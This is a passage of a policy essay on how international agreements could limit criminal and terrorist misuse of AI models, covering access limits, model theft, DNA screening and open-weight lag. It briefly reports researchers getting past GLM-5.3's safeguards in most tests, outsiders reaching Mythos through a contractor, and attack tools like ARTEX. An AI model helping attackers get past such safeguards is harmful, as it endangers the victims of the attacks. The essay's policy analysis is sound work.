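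Other measures work without anyone identifying the attacker. A hospital can patch a flaw without knowing whether a gang or an intelligence service was about to exploit it, and a developer can refuse a dangerous request without knowing who employs the user. Governments would probably insist on exempting their own hacking units from any rule about safeguards, much as the nuclear terrorism convention exempts armed forces. Such an exemption would be hard to limit to government work, because a contractor who gets an unrestricted model from a government can also use it for private crimes, as the hacker in the Yahoo case allegedly did with his access.

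## Whether an agreement between states could reach non-state groups

Terrorists and criminals don't sign agreements, so governments can stop them only through companies and other bodies that a state controls. For this to work, the government has to turn its promise into a law or a firm request, the company has to comply, and the attacker must not be able to get the same thing elsewhere. The last condition is often the hardest to meet, because someone refused by one chatbot can try another.

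Governments could require something at six points along this path.

| Duty | What it could prevent | Who could check it from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | A developer releasing a dangerous model without knowing it | Nobody until release, then anyone with access |
| Limits on who may use dangerous abilities | An attacker using a model on the developer's computers | Anyone with a test account, in part |
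| Security against theft | A thief running a copy without safeguards | Only an inspector whom the developer lets in |
| Screening of DNA orders | A would-be bioterrorist buying genetic material | Anyone allowed to place test orders |
| Faster repair of software flaws | Attacks through known flaws, whoever launches them | Almost anyone, since software firms announce repairs |
| Incident reports | The same attack on the next victim | Victims who discover an attack themselves |

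Testing a model can show its developer which abilities to restrict, though testing alone doesn't prevent misuse. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026), a US executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. National security agencies use a classified test to decide which models qualify. Developers can decline. The order also concentrates on cyber abilities, so a model that is dangerous only in biology might not qualify.

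### Mythos, Astra and Fable 5

Developers tried several ways of limiting access in 2026. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders from its announcement on 7 April (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. This is the company's own count, and it does not show how many of the vulnerabilities were repaired.

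OpenAI restricted access only to GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. A school or a shop can therefore use the model without those abilities being open to strangers, but this relies on safeguards to tell ordinary requests from advanced hacking requests. Withholding a whole model avoids that problem but also denies it to ordinary users. Even so, an unauthorised group got into Mythos through a contractor on the first day.

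Criminals can also use other people's accounts. Amazon found a campaign in which thieves stole the credentials companies use to pay for AI models, then used that access to look for more credentials, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. A rule about who may open an account doesn't stop someone who takes over an existing one, so a state would also have to require developers to watch for unusual use.

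The US government tried a cruder limit in June, when it barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, partly because it feared that non-state actors would get around the model's safeguards. Anthropic then suspended the model worldwide. The South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* reported that the restrictions gave Chinese rivals an opportunity abroad. If customers move to open-weight models, the limit may leave more people using models with weaker safeguards.

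These cases show that a state can get a leading developer to restrict a model quickly, and that some developers will do it without being told. They also show that restrictions can leave developers of open-source software and small security teams without advanced defensive tools. Z.ai, the Chinese company also known as Zhipu, argued that these groups should have such tools too, according to Baptista and Chen. Z.ai has a commercial interest in this argument, but the argument has merit because attackers often get in through software that small teams maintain.

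### Theft of models

A developer can limit access to a model only while no outsider has a copy. In 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted a copy that anyone could download. Developers now guard their best models more closely, and the EU's code of practice describes the kind of intruder they must be able to keep out.

Someone able to steal a model from a leading developer is more likely to work for a state than for a gang. But a spy could pass the model on, and criminals could then run it as easily as a published one. Security against foreign governments therefore also protects against criminals. An agreement limited to non-state actors would leave out the most likely thieves, unless governments also promised not to steal from each other's companies.

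A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing it, through *distillation*, which means training one model on another's answers. In September three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this maliciously. China called the accusation groundless, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Distillation requires only access to the answers, so guarding the stored parameters doesn't prevent it. If the copying company then publishes its model, criminals can use the copied abilities too.

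### Screening DNA orders

Biology has a point of control that software lacks, because genetic material is a physical product. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and ask whether the customer has a legitimate use. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have done this voluntarily since 2009. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it can undercut its competitors, which is a good reason for governments to require it everywhere.

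Screening also needs testing. In a study published in 2024, researchers at MIT sent 38 suppliers orders that careful screening should have caught, and 36 filled them. Researchers led by Microsoft reported in 2025 that screening software missed some harmful proteins that AI tools had redesigned. Suppliers then updated the software, and it caught most of these proteins. A duty to screen would therefore have to include regular updates and test orders. It would also have to cover the makers of machines that produce DNA in a customer's own laboratory.

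A country outside the agreement would weaken DNA screening less than it would weaken controls on AI models. DNA ordered from that country has to cross a border, where customs officers can stop some of the parcels from suppliers that don't screen, but governments can do little to stop someone from downloading a model. Screening wouldn't stop anyone who gets a pathogen from nature or a hospital, though, or who already has it, as the FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters did.

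### Why open-weight models are the hardest case

A developer can't recall an open-weight model once it is released, so a short delay before release changes little. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai said it would withhold the parameters of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks and give selected security partners access first, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary limits with the lasting registration rules that OpenAI and Anthropic apply to their most capable models for finding exploits.

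Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, while the same attempts failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and gains if customers distrust open models. But other researchers can repeat the tests on GLM-5.3 because its parameters are public.

Withdrawing a program or model after release achieves little. ARTEX is a freely available program that uses AI models to automate attacks. Its author took it down on 8 October after reports of abuse, but the FBI said in November that copies were still spreading. Researchers had found more than 1,600 installations exposed on the internet. People can copy a model's parameters in the same way. According to The Vanguard USA, the FBI also found that attackers using ARTEX mostly chose Chinese models.

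However, by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to it, according to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (cited in Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). This is only mildly reassuring, since victims rarely learn which model an attacker used.

### How much time restricting the leading models buys

Restricting a leading model keeps its abilities from most attackers until someone publishes an open-weight model that is about as good. The time this takes is the *lag*. Epoch AI, a research organisation, puts the lag in general ability at about four months. AISI puts it at four to seven months on cyber tasks, because GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and just under seven on simulated networks. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found a similar lag. It reports that GLM-5.2,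 released on 16 June, was about as capable at cyber tasks as a closed model released in February.

Mythos gives a more direct measurement. Anthropic announced it on 7 April, and if Z.ai kept to its two-week delay, it published GLM-5.3 around 28 August, 143 days later. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in one test of building working exploits, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. By that measure, restricting Mythos delayed the publication of a model with similar exploit-building ability by a little under five months.

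Other tests give different results. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch's combined index of cyber tests and places GLM-5.3 level with closed models from before Mythos. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a security company's test that found no lag: GLM-5.3 and a DeepSeek model matched or beat five closed models, none of them Anthropic's. Four to seven months is a reasonable working figure for the lag, but a government shouldn't plan as if it were guaranteed.

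A lag of four to seven months is about 17 to 30 weeks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a software company needs eight weeks with a restricted model to find and repair the worst flaws in its product. A hospital that installs the repairs three weeks later is safe from those flaws after 11 weeks, well before an open-weight model catches up. A hospital that updates its computers only twice a year might wait another 26 weeks, or 34 in all, leaving it exposed for up to 17 weeks with the shorter lag and four weeks with the longer one. Paying for that hospital's updates would protect it more than adding a month or two to the lag.

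The lag also gives defenders a better tool. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks leading models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model with a four-month lead can complete tasks about 1.8 times as long (2 to the power of 4/4.7), and one with a seven-month lead can complete tasks about 2.8 times as long. The advantage disappears if the banks and hospitals that need protection can't use the restricted model, or can't act on what it finds.

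Many attacks don't require anything so advanced. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) describes 25 operations in August and September that used open-weight models from Z.ai and DeepSeek against at least 19 organisations. Neither company's models refused. Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks suspect Chinese intelligence gathering, so this probably wasn't a non-state group, but they think one person or a small team carried out all the operations. The attackers exploited familiar kinds of flaws, and the researchers concluded that ordinary patching still works.

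A few months would help less in biology. AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other abilities, so the lag in biology may be different. Governments can't repair people's immune systems the way a company repairs software. They could use the time to tighten DNA screening and check which laboratories hold dangerous pathogens, but both would take longer than a few months in most countries.

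All of this time already exists, because the leading American companies restrict their models without an international agreement. An agreement that only formalized their current practice would add nothing. To add more time, it would have to delay or weaken the open-weight models that catch up to theirs.

### How much one outsider could undo

Such an agreement would have to begin with China, since Chinese companies made the strongest open-weight models in these cyber tests. The Chinese government has started to act on its own, and in October its Ministry of Commerce proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot have since released models with reduced offensive abilities, and that Alibaba released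 its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing its parameters.

This is the best evidence so far that a state can influence open-weight developers. The companies responded while the ban was still a draft, although some may also have had commercial reasons. A researcher at a Chinese safety company told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material from training makes misuse harder but cannot eliminate the risk. Anyone with a copy of the older models can also still use them.

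Few states besides the United States and China would matter at first, because those two have the leading developers. The 16 companies that first signed the Seoul commitments come from only six countries, which are the United States, China, Canada, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. But an agreement can extend the lag only until the best developer outside it catches up. Suppose Chinese open-weight models trail the leaders by five months, a French developer by 12 and a Korean one by 18 (these numbers are also invented). If the United States and China both restrict such models, the lag rises from five months to 12, and if France joins too, it rises to 18. If every country except China joins, the lag stays at five months.

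One state outside the agreement therefore doesn't make it worthless unless that state is nearly as advanced as the members. But it would become more advanced if talented people moved there, or if a member's company opened an office there to publish what it couldn't publish at home. The members would also have to restrict their own developers indefinitely while a competitor gained customers, and getting them to do that might be harder than getting them to sign.

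### Which promises outsiders could check

A promise not to publish certain models is the easiest to verify, because any government can download an open-weight model and test it. American testers at CAISI did this with GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, and found Kimi K3 more capable on cyber tasks. But a violation becomes visible only when it is too late to reverse.

Checking safeguards on a closed model is harder. A foreign tester can open an account and see which requests the model refuses, but can't see whether the developer investigates suspicious users or gives some customers a less restricted version. Other governments mostly have to trust the developer and the government that supervises it on testing before release and security against theft. Inspectors could visit, but they would see a rival's most valuable secrets. According to Asia Society, Chinese researchers argue that a proper safety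 assessment requires access to the system, and people in Washington can easily interpret this as a demand for American technology.

Other countries can check a state's incident reports when the victim is abroad. OpenAI could hardly have kept the Hugging Face attack secret for long, because Hugging Face itself announced the break-in. But if a developer notices a customer planning an attack and says nothing, other countries may never find out. A year without reports could mean that a government's companies had no incidents or that they hid them. Requiring companies to keep records for later inspection would help somewhat, as would protecting employees who report a cover-up.

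The Biological Weapons Convention has lasted half a century without a system for checking compliance, so governments don't always insist on one. But a government that suspected other countries of cheating would have more reason to let its own companies publish their models, since they would lose customers by holding back. Outsiders can test published models and DNA suppliers, so suspicion would be less likely to undermine rules about them than rules about what happens inside a developer.

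### What Washington and Beijing could deliver

Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments: the people who know how to test models mostly lack authority over them. In the United States, CAISI has voluntary testing arrangements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, but it can't block a release. In April, the White House forced out CAISI's new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to temporarily stop publishing evaluations. It published one on GLM-5.2 in July, so the pause either ended quickly or didn't apply to Chinese models.

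China has more authority over AI companies than the United States but less specialised testing. Its internet regulator requires security assessments before a company can offer a generative AI service to the public, so Beijing can already block a public launch. The main Chinese network for AI safety doesn't test models itself, although several of its members do. The foreign ministry, which represents China in AI talks, can't direct the regulators, planners and security agencies that would have to carry out a deal. An American tester might therefore meet a Chinese diplomat who has no technical staff, with nobody present from the regulator that could act.

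Asia Society expects the two governments to need at least one to two years to set up modest measures, such as exchanges between testers and narrow steps against cyber and biological misuse. It considers biological and nuclear dangers easier to start with than cyber, because neither government wants those capabilities to spread, whereas each suspects the other of hacking. The US nuclear weapons agency also has relevant experience, having tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a classified setting since 2024. Even so, one to two years is two to six times as long as the cyber lag.

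### Declarations, shared tests, channels and treaties

A declaration is not legally binding, but one that names biological misuse could help a health ministry argue for a law on DNA screening. Shared tests can give governments new information. If American and Chinese testers used the same measure of how much a model helps a novice, they could at least agree on which models were dangerous. The results would keep a model from a terrorist only if a government or a company acted on them.

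An incident channel can limit the damage after something goes wrong. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that the channel Washington and Beijing are setting up requires both to admit they are vulnerable, but not to trust each other first. The channel will help only if both sides answer, and in 1999 American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts after US planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The Straits Times also notes that the arrangement doesn't involve the private sector.

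A treaty is the only one of the four that could legally oblige governments to restrict open-weight models or require DNA screening, and it could survive a change of president. But in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of Brookings calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". A treaty would also be slow. The convention on nuclear terrorism took more than eight years, long enough at the current lag for open-weight models to catch up with the leading models over a dozen times. A treaty would therefore have to set lasting duties, such as testing and screening, and leave the exact thresholds to a body that could change them every few months.

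Governments could also coordinate national rules without signing anything. If China adopted its export ban and the United States placed similar limits on its own open-weight developers, each could test what the other's companies published and relax its rules if the other cheated. This would be faster than a treaty and would deal with the models that criminals can most easily use. But one analyst told Ding and Anderson that China might treat advanced cyber models as strategic assets to keep for itself. Its own hackers could then go on using them.
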